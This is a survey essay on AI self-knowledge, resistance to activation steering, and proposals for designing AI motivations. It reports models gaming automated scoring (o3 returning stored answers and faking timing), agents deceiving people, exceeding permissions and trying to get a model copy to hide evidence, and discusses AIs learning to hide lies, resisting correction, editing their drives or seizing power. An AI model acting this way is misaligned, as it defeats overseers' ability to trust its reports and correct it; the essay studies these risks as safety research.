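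Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, mainly made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behavior, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The three largest models did not describe themselves noticeably more accurately than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

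These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing special for each model to know. The researchers estimated how much there was to know with the formula

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The actual figure was only about 4% for getting exam questions right, but as high as 97% for agents that were supposed to follow a policy.

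On the two policy evaluations, the model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general, by 0.20 in both cases. But other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour about equally well or better, so this difference does not show self-knowledge. The models also saw only the beginning of each task, which makes a long series of actions hard to predict.

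### How both results can hold

Betley's study tested whether models could identify the direction of their tendencies, while Blandfort and Pawar's tested whether they could identify where those tendencies were strongest. A dieter may know that she eats too much without knowing whether she eats more at weddings or at work. If a model gives in to 30% of objections about law and 10% about mathematics, predicting 20% for both would describe it fairly overall but would get no credit for ranking the two subjects.

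An implanted habit is also unusually easy for a model to describe. The fine-tuning examples all train the same behavior, and that training can also change how the model describes itself. Ordinary tendencies come from training that covers thousands of situations and also teaches the model to describe itself as honest and helpful. That description may have little relation to how often the model is honest in any particular situation.

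Blandfort and Pawar suggest another reason. When a model processes a particular question, its computation already partly contains the answer it will give, so training can teach the model to report that answer. This could explain a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. But a rate across many situations exists only in the weights and not in any one computation.

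Plunkett's results fit this explanation poorly. A preference for high ceilings also appears only across many choices, and the models could report it before they were trained to report. Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences they had not implanted, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would like. Without training in reporting, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40, much higher than the averages of 0.04 to 0.24 that Blandfort and Pawar found when they asked models about themselves. But common sense about people could produce both the choice and the report, and the experiment had no control to rule this out, such as asking a different model to guess the weights.

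To settle the dispute, researchers would need a tendency that arose in ordinary training, sets one model apart from similar models and does not appear in any text the model has read about itself. They would also need to measure it without asking the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do that by training a small part of a model on blatant examples of a behaviour and measuring how much of it the model picks up. A model that already has a hidden form of the tendency learns it more readily.

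They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When they trained only 5% of the parameters in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, the model showed 64% as much of this behaviour as when they trained the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for two behaviours the model was not known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. In a similar comparison, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress, learned to do so more readily than two models without that tendency.

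Kane and colleagues did not ask the models to describe themselves, but a follow-up study could. If Gemma predicted its own distress better than other models predicted Gemma's, that would show some self-knowledge. Researchers could then train Gemma to stay calm, using only examples of calm answers, and ask it to predict its distress again. The predicted distress should fall by about as much as the actual distress, and a second model given the same questions should predict Gemma's distress less accurately.

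A model's denial would be hard to interpret in any such test. Seven of the models that Kane and colleagues examined had received extra training not to confess their hidden habits. A model like this can deny a habit because it learned to, whether or not it represents the habit internally.

### Recovering from an outside push

There is less evidence on whether models act against their tendencies. The most detailed experiment uses activation steering, which works like Lindsey's injections. Researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's activations at every step as it writes, to push its writing towards a topic. They can find these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics.

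McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations while steering them towards unrelated topics. They adjusted the strength of each steering intervention so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model scored the attempts and noted whenever the steered model openly started again.

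In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability instead. Its first attempt scored 0 and its second scored 75. The second answer still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

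Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it also improved its answer. The other four models, all smaller, did this less than 1% of the time. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so the restarts were a response to steering. The difference between models may not be due to size, since they also differed in design and training.

The researchers then added an instruction telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 31.7% of its answers and improved in 14.8%. The instruction made the model restart more often, but about half of its restarts succeeded either way. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction had the same effect.

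McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the features involved by comparing the model's activations on answers that matched their questions with those on answers that did not. They found 26 features that differed. Setting these to zero during steering reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting other, similarly active features to zero did not reduce recoveries (the rate was 4.2%), and the 26 features also mattered for a new set of questions. The design resembles Figner's use of magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the human prefrontal cortex. But nearly three quarters of the recoveries remained, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

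Another control weakens the case that the restarts come from introspection. The researchers gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. The unsteered model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison, and about 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded. The model can therefore detect the problem from the text alone, and steering makes it less likely both to start again and to succeed when it does.

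It is less clear how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, while the steering continues. It may simply be continuing the on-topic sentences it has just written. To test this, the researchers had the steered model continue an equally long passage of ordinary on-topic text. Its continuation scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 without any such passage and 54.5 for the text it wrote after correcting itself. On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from something inside the model, or from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger reminder than ordinary text.

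This is a kind of resistance, but it differs from a dieter's in two ways. First, the model recovers only after going wrong, like someone who stops eating halfway through a slice of cake, and nothing in the experiment required it to foresee the push. Second, the push came from outside. Training had not given Llama a tendency to write about body positions, and its trained tendency to answer the question presumably brought it back. The experiment therefore shows that a trained tendency can survive interference, but not that a model can resist one of its own trained tendencies, as a dieter would.

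Resistance to steering protects a model's trained tendencies, so it is not clearly good for safety. Developers can use steering to make a model more honest, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot tell helpful steering from harmful steering. Researchers have also seen models behave strategically in tests to keep their existing preferences, which again protects trained tendencies instead of opposing them.

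### Agents that disavow what they do

The closest parallel to a person who knows they shouldn't eat the cake but eats it anyway comes from models working on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, gives them programming and research problems that are scored automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. When asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 wrote one that found the correct answer already stored by the scoring system and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

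METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. When asked in general terms, models say they would never cheat.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. On one of those it cheated in every run. It could see the whole scoring program in these tasks, which may have tempted it in the way that visible treats shortened children's waits in Mischel and Ebbesen's experiment. The tasks were also harder, though, and used different software around the model.

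Instructions did very little to reduce cheating. METR ran o3 on one research task 20 times with each of several added instructions. The model still planned to cheat in most runs when told to solve the task as intended or told not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the work as help for scientists. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in this way, although the people who tried its tasks earned more for better scores. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

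The problem persists in newer models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The cheating was so common that METR could not reliably measure how long a task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. In its summary of the evaluation, METR does not mention asking GPT-5.6 Sol whether its exploits were what the user wanted.

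METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme steps to gain lasting power. These findings fit a strong pull towards completing the current task better than they fit a long-term plan.

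### Weakness of will or learned talk

Philosophers say that someone shows weakness of will when she judges that one action is best and freely does another. o3 cheated and then said, when METR asked, that the user would not have wanted it to. This answer was about the user's intention, so it does not show whether o3 had any goal of its own that cheating went against. Similarly, an employee who naps at his desk may know that his manager would object, but he is weak-willed only if he himself thinks he ought to be working.

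The rival reading is that models have only learned to say they disavow cheating. Some training rewards them for high scores on tasks that a program can check, and some rewards them for saying the right things about honesty. A model could learn both lessons separately, cheating when it sees a scoring program and condemning cheating when asked about it, without any conflict between the two. METR similarly suggests that models cheat on its tasks because these probably resemble the training that rewards high scores more than the training that rewards obedience. If so, the lapses are not confined to situations that training rarely covered, where Alexander expected weakness of will to appear.

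o3 did give different answers about different tasks, so it was not just apologising by reflex. It must have compared the plan with the task in some way. But a different model reading the same plan could do that too, and nobody needs self-knowledge to see that copying the stored answer is cheating. METR could check this by putting the same question to other models. Evidence of concealment is more suggestive. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding something requires some representation of what other people would object to, though again this need not be the model's own objection.

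A better test would let the model precommit. Before starting a task, it could choose whether to lock the files that contain the scoring program. Locking them would not interfere with any honest solution. If the model expected to cheat and had a goal that cheating would frustrate, it should lock them, much as the simulated walkers of Evans and colleagues took the longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The researchers would have to offer the choice without hinting that locking was the approved answer, because a model trained to look obedient might lock the files for that reason alone. They should also include tasks with no flaw to exploit. If the model locked the files equally often in both kinds of task, it would probably be following a general rule about good conduct rather than acting on a prediction about its own behavior.

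## Proposals for designing an AI's motivations

Several proposals for giving an AI good motives borrow from human drives. For example, a model would need such a motive to lock its scoring program so that it couldn't cheat. The proposals rest mostly on argument because researchers have tested very little of them.

### Choosing the drives

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives that engineers could build into an AGI into three groups. One group contains drives that may be necessary for intelligence. He thinks curiosity is one of these, at least early in training, when an agent knows too little to see why exploring is useful. Later, the agent could explore because exploring has been useful before, and engineers could probably switch the curiosity drive off. The agent may also need a drive to attend to people and language, or it might spend its time finding patterns in clouds.

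Another group contains the remaining human drives, from hunger to the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes doubts that intelligence requires social instincts, because these vary widely among generally intelligent people. The last group contains every drive that people don't have but a programmer could invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

Byrnes expects programmers to choose invented drives by default because they are the easiest to write. Someone who wants an AI to make money will reward it for making money. This works well while the AI knows only ordinary ways to earn it, but once the AI can hack into the bank's website, the same reward encourages hacking. Sympathy is much harder to build. Nobody knows exactly how the brain produces it, and an AGI could work without it, so Byrnes thinks researchers will leave it until too late.

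In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) complains that researchers neglect the question of what to reward. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably give it a few paragraphs and spend the rest on how to maximise whatever reward the programmer chose. Yet small changes to the reward can greatly change what a program learns to do. If programmers swapped the rewards for winning and losing in AlphaZero, a game-playing program, it would become superhumanly good at losing.

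Penalising lies is one of his examples of why the problem is hard, because a reward function can penalise only the lies it detects. Suppose an agent gains 2 points for each lie and loses 10 if the lie is detected. If half its lies are detected, it averages 2 − 5 = −3 points per lie and does better to be honest. If it learns to lie so well that only a tenth are detected, it averages 2 − 1 = 1 point per lie, and the penalty has taught it to hide its lies rather than to be honest.

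Parents also punish only the lies they discover, yet many adults feel bad about lies that nobody will ever find out about. In his companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that human social instincts seem to prove that a reward function can produce agents that are not ruthless. He suspects that the brain's reward function responds to thoughts as well as events, so someone who has cheated a friend feels bad just thinking about that friend. To copy this, engineers would need a reward function that could read some of an AI's thoughts.

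Some of Byrnes's readers find the human example less reassuring. They point out that people lived alongside slavery for most of history without much discomfort, and that fear of punishment may explain a lot of good behaviour. Byrnes largely agrees, and says he cites human kindness only to show that it is possible. That possibility is enough to justify research, but not enough to justify trusting an AI because it has a copy of human instincts.

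Language models raise another difficulty for his forecast. One reader of the 2025 post notes that developers already use elaborate reward signals, such as having a second model judge answers against written principles. The same reader agrees that hardly anyone compares different reward functions to see what they produce. Byrnes thinks today's language models behave fairly well mainly because they imitate human writing, and he expects AGI to come from systems that don't. If he is wrong about that, programmers may be starting from a mind that already has some human concepts or habits.

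Byrnes sees two ways to avoid dangerous invented drives. Engineers could copy the human social instincts, preferably leaving out jealousy and the pursuit of status. They would not know exactly what goals the AI would form, but they might trust it as they would a decent person, because they would know how it came by its goals. Alternatively, they could try to make a controlled AI by deciding in advance what it should want. For example, it could want to do whatever its supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to write that drive either.

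An AI with social instincts might restrain its anger out of sympathy, as people do, but it might also decide that other things are more worthwhile than obeying. An AI controlled by a drive to obey is safe only as long as nothing leads it to act against that drive.

### Drives that learning cannot change

LeCun argued in 2019 that AI would have no instincts unless someone built them in. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes building some in through an "intrinsic cost module", which calculates a single number for the agent's discomfort. The agent predicts the results of different actions and chooses the plan with the least expected discomfort. A separate part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort.

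LeCun suggests that the module could register damage, a low battery, new experiences, praise from people, and joy or pain in people nearby. The module is hardwired, unlike the critic, which learns. LeCun wants the module to be impossible to change so that the agent cannot drift into bad behaviour.

The dieter is a good test of this idea. Her genes supply her hunger, and she cannot unlearn it, but she can still keep it from deciding what she eats. A robot with a fixed dislike of human pain would have similar options:

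- It could avoid the trigger, as she does by giving the cake away. If it worked where it never saw anyone suffer, its dislike of suffering would have little effect on what it did.
- Another drive could outvote the dislike. Suppose seeing someone in pain adds 3 to the robot's discomfort and an empty battery adds 5. If the only free socket is the one that powers a patient's pain-relief pump, the robot will unplug the pump.
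- It could deprive the drive of accurate input. Saccharin tastes sweet without supplying calories, and a robot could likewise turn off its camera or look at something that the module mistakes for happy people.

Byrnes thinks the last of these is especially likely. LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for whether the robot is near people, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict these ratings and then freeze it inside the module.

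He imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, for which they thank it constantly. Such an AI could get the best possible rating on every question. He also imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people and starts editing them, until it finds a strange texture that the frozen network scores even higher. Freezing the network prevents the AI from corrupting it, but also prevents it from being updated to correct its mistakes.

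A capable AI might also find a way to edit the module, regardless of LeCun's intent. Byrnes's example of planning surgery on one's own drives shows that such a plan may score well on the same drives it would change. Whether LeCun's agent would want to edit its module depends on how it scores the future. If it applies its present module to an imagined future, disabling the battery drive gains nothing, because the imagined battery is still empty. But if the critic predicts the number that the altered module will produce, disabling the drive scores very well. LeCun's design uses both the module and the critic to judge plans, so either outcome is possible.

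The more ordinary drives are risky too. An AI that dislikes having an empty battery has a reason to secure a power supply that people cannot cut off. Byrnes argues that treating such an AI well may not make it a good colleague. Most people get hungry and still make good colleagues when treated well, but he points out that they also have social instincts, and that a sociopath may betray people who treat him kindly when he would benefit.

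LeCun's paper reports no experiments on this. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. It adds that the design is worth studying even if nobody plans to use it, as practice for finding flaws in the safety proposals that AIs will write.

### How long to keep correcting an AI's desires

Designers who have chosen an AI's drives must also decide how long those drives should keep shaping what it wants. Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to desire. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact without changing her desires, but if she tries a new activity and enjoys it, she acquires a desire to do it again. An AGI must keep learning facts to be useful, but engineers could stop its desires from changing.

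If designers never stop training an AI, its desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. If they stop, they have to accept whatever desires the AI has by then, which may depend on accidents such as the order of its training.

Those desires may not stay the same in practice either. In 2023 Byrnes suggested finding the concept of human flourishing inside an AGI, making the AGI want it very strongly and protecting that desire from further change. He has since become more pessimistic, because a concept is a loose set of associations that can conflict in new situations. Suppose the AGI could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. He might become happier and better informed, but lose his friends and his sense of purpose. A person who wasn't sure whether that counted as flourishing would think about it from several angles and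 see how she felt. Byrnes doubts that an AGI without human drives would have anything like those feelings to consult.

Several readers replied that Anthropic's Claude models already judge unfamiliar moral cases fairly well without human drives. Byrnes conceded that he might have missed something. He still expects imitation of people to matter less in future systems, and the readers' evidence comes from models that learned mostly by imitation.

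Stopping early is not enough to prevent the AI from exploiting errors in its reward. Byrnes thinks an AI would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learned "don't mislead people", since the annoyance that follows getting caught is easier to notice. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

Once an AI understands that training can alter what it wants, it may avoid anything that would change its aims, including correction by its developers, much as Turner's robot leaves its reward button alone. Byrnes considers such resistance very likely but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as a sign that they are growing wiser.

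Developers therefore have a timing problem. An AI is easiest to correct before it understands its situation, but at that stage it may also lack the concepts they want it to care about. Language models reduce this problem because they learn such concepts from text first.

A more selective approach would stop only some changes. Byrnes suspects that compassion works this way. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people when they are present. When they are absent, it still reacts to the thought of them but stops updating what it has learned. So a woman who cheats an absent friend and gets away with it does not learn from this to stop caring about him. In July 2026 Byrnes added that he no longer considers this central to why people are kind.

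The same mechanism can preserve a bad reaction. Someone with a phobia of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones and stay afraid, because the thought of a spider is enough to cause the fear, and nothing in the brain marks the fear as a mistake. Therapists can often treat such phobias with carefully planned exposure, so protected reactions are not always permanent. But engineers who protected an AI's desires would have to know beforehand whether those desires were more like compassion or a phobia.

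### Drives that can be satisfied

A bad drive may do little harm if it is easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers give an AI almost anything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. For example, they could give high scores to an AI that wants them. If the AI wanted its training algorithm to reward it, they could run that algorithm on a copy of the model and never use that copy.

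Redwood's main comparison is with hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but they rarely need to, because stable societies usually give people honest ways to get food. In such societies, hunger is compatible with being a good person, even though it is not a moral motive.

A hungry dog illustrates why developers might not want to keep an AI wanting more. The dog may work harder for a trainer who controls all its food, but hunger makes it less useful when she can't see what it is doing or when it can get food elsewhere. Developers want AIs to do safety research that people cannot easily check, which is like the dog working out of the trainer's sight. An AI that badly wants a high score might produce research that looks good instead of research that is right. If it were sure of getting a high score, any wish it had to help would have more influence on its work.

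To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a modest guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble would give it a 99% chance of whatever it most wanted among the things developers could easily provide, and a 1% chance of an ordinary outcome. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI had no preference between the two options. In deployment, they would give it that payment whenever it appeared to cooperate.

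If all its unintended preferences were cheap to satisfy, the AI should then cooperate whenever

p < 0.99 × c

where p is its estimate of the chance that it could successfully seize control, and c is how confident it is that its developers will pay. With c at 90%, it would need about an 89% chance of success before rebelling. With c at 30%, a 30% chance would be enough, so developers who broke their promises would undermine the whole scheme. It also offers little protection against an AI that is nearly certain to win, and Redwood does not present it as a solution for systems far more powerful than people.

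Another danger is that the AI has hidden ambitions. If 90% of its motivation came from wanting high scores and 10% from wanting power, satisfying the first desire would leave the desire for power to drive most of its behaviour. Similarly, well-fed citizens who hate their government have more time and energy to organise against it. The AI could still lose its high scores if developers caught it misbehaving, which might make it more careful, but it might also use its time to sabotage their research.

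A satisfied AI could also become lazy. A wish for reward may keep a model working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Developers could train a satisfied AI to try harder, but that might teach it to want more, just as people get used to a higher income. Redwood suggests measuring any loss of effort before using the method widely.

The only direct evidence is two informal chats with Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model mostly denied having preferences of this kind. In one, it chose a guaranteed $50 donation to charity over a 90% chance of whatever it wanted most. But the experimenter had mistakenly made the guaranteed option at least as good as the gamble, so the choice revealed almost nothing.

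The trial in which people stopped taking semaglutide gives the general idea some support, since weakening a drive helped people far more than telling them to resist it. However, a dieter can't satisfy her hunger by eating without breaking her diet, and Redwood's method only works for drives that developers can satisfy without giving up anything important. These may include a wish for a high score, but not a wish to influence the model that developers deploy.

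It also requires preferences that have a limit. In Pihlakas's tests, two language models sometimes pushed a level far above its target even though this lost them points, so an AI may not stop when it has enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will probably have many strange preferences, and that if even one is open-ended, the AI can always use more matter and energy to get a little more of what it wants.

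### How human the motives must be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that an AI can want more without deciding to take it. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, thinks the decision to seize power depends on four things: how content the AI is with its best honest option, how much it dislikes the means of seizing power, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power. An open-ended preference affects only the last of these.

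He mainly argues against the claim that an AI with alien motives must be catastrophic. He calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, whether or not any person has that motive. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive if it had the same concept of a paperclip as people do.

Carlsmith accepts that if an AI reshaped the whole future to suit slightly wrong values, the result could be worthless to people. He wants people to build an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize control instead, which he thinks leaves more room for error. The AI's most important motives would then apply to its actions rather than to outcomes. An agent that is honest in this sense will not lie now, even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later, because it is not trying to minimise lies.

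He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about such cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them will betray us. The AI is safe if schmonesty and honesty also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

Carlsmith's evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Programs that recognise cats can fail on doctored pictures that would not fool a person, so they apparently use a somewhat alien concept of a cat. They are still right about most new pictures. Asking such a program to produce the most catlike image possible would test its concept much more severely. Carlsmith thinks rejecting bad actions is more like recognising cats, while reshaping the future is more like producing the most catlike image.

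The comparison with a cat recogniser is weakest for an AI that plans. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 ways of gaining power and its sense of schmonesty correctly rejects 99% of them. It can then choose the best of the remaining ten. A cat recogniser with the same accuracy makes scattered mistakes, but it doesn't search for pictures it will get wrong. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". It would arise even if the AI's scruples were perfectly human, so he also wants developers to limit the AI's opportunities, which would leave it fewer routes to search.

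The strength of the scruple matters too. If it is weak, the AI may lie when enough power is at stake. If it is absolute, the AI may become useless because it is preoccupied with avoiding even a tiny risk of saying something false. The AI's concepts could also change as it learns more about the world, so that "lying" no longer applies to the same actions.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that we learn little from an AI's good behaviour in new situations, because an AI that only wanted reward would also behave well for as long as it could not escape control. The reader adds that people follow moral rules largely because they want to see themselves as good, while an AI trained to get results might treat the rules as something to work around. Byrnes's account of pride makes the claim about people plausible. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's tasks and then said the user would not have wanted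 it to, which is at least consistent with the claim about AIs.

Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a superhuman AI with alien motives that nobody understood. He hopes that less capable AIs, which are easier to contain and test, can help researchers find a better approach before anyone builds one.

### Deciding which drives an AI should oppose

Developers want an AI to resist its own tendency to flatter, but not its tendency to accept correction. The proposals differ on who decides which drives the AI should resist, and when that decision is made.

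| Proposal | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|
| Copy human social instincts | The AI, guided by those instincts | Whenever its drives conflict |
| Make a controlled AI | Engineers, then its supervisor | Before training, then through instructions |
| LeCun's fixed cost module | Engineers | Once, before training |
| Stop changing desires | Engineers, or the AI if it acts first | When the changes stop |
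| Satisfy cheap preferences | Developers | During tests and deployment |
| Carlsmith's instruction-following | People who give instructions | Before and during each task |

LeCun's design depends most on getting the drives right at the start. If the engineers accidentally built a module that made the AI want the heroin drip, they would want the AI to resist that drive, but the design gives it no other standard to judge the drive by. An AI with several social instincts could use sympathy to resist a bad drive. Its sense of fairness could also lead it to oppose its developers, who might not be able to tell whether it was right.

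Redwood's proposal partly avoids the question of which preferences are good, because developers first ask what it would take to satisfy each one. An AI can keep its wish for a high score, just as people keep their hunger. Developers still have to identify any desire for power, because they cannot safely satisfy it.

Carlsmith leaves the judgement with people for longer, so they have more chances to notice and correct mistakes. But they can do this only if the AI accepts correction even when it foresees that correction will frustrate its other aims. An AI that could protect its work from its own tendency to flatter might use the same foresight to protect its aims from its developers. It would need a reason to guard against flattery but not against its developers, and none of these proposals yet includes a way to give it a reason it would keep acting on.
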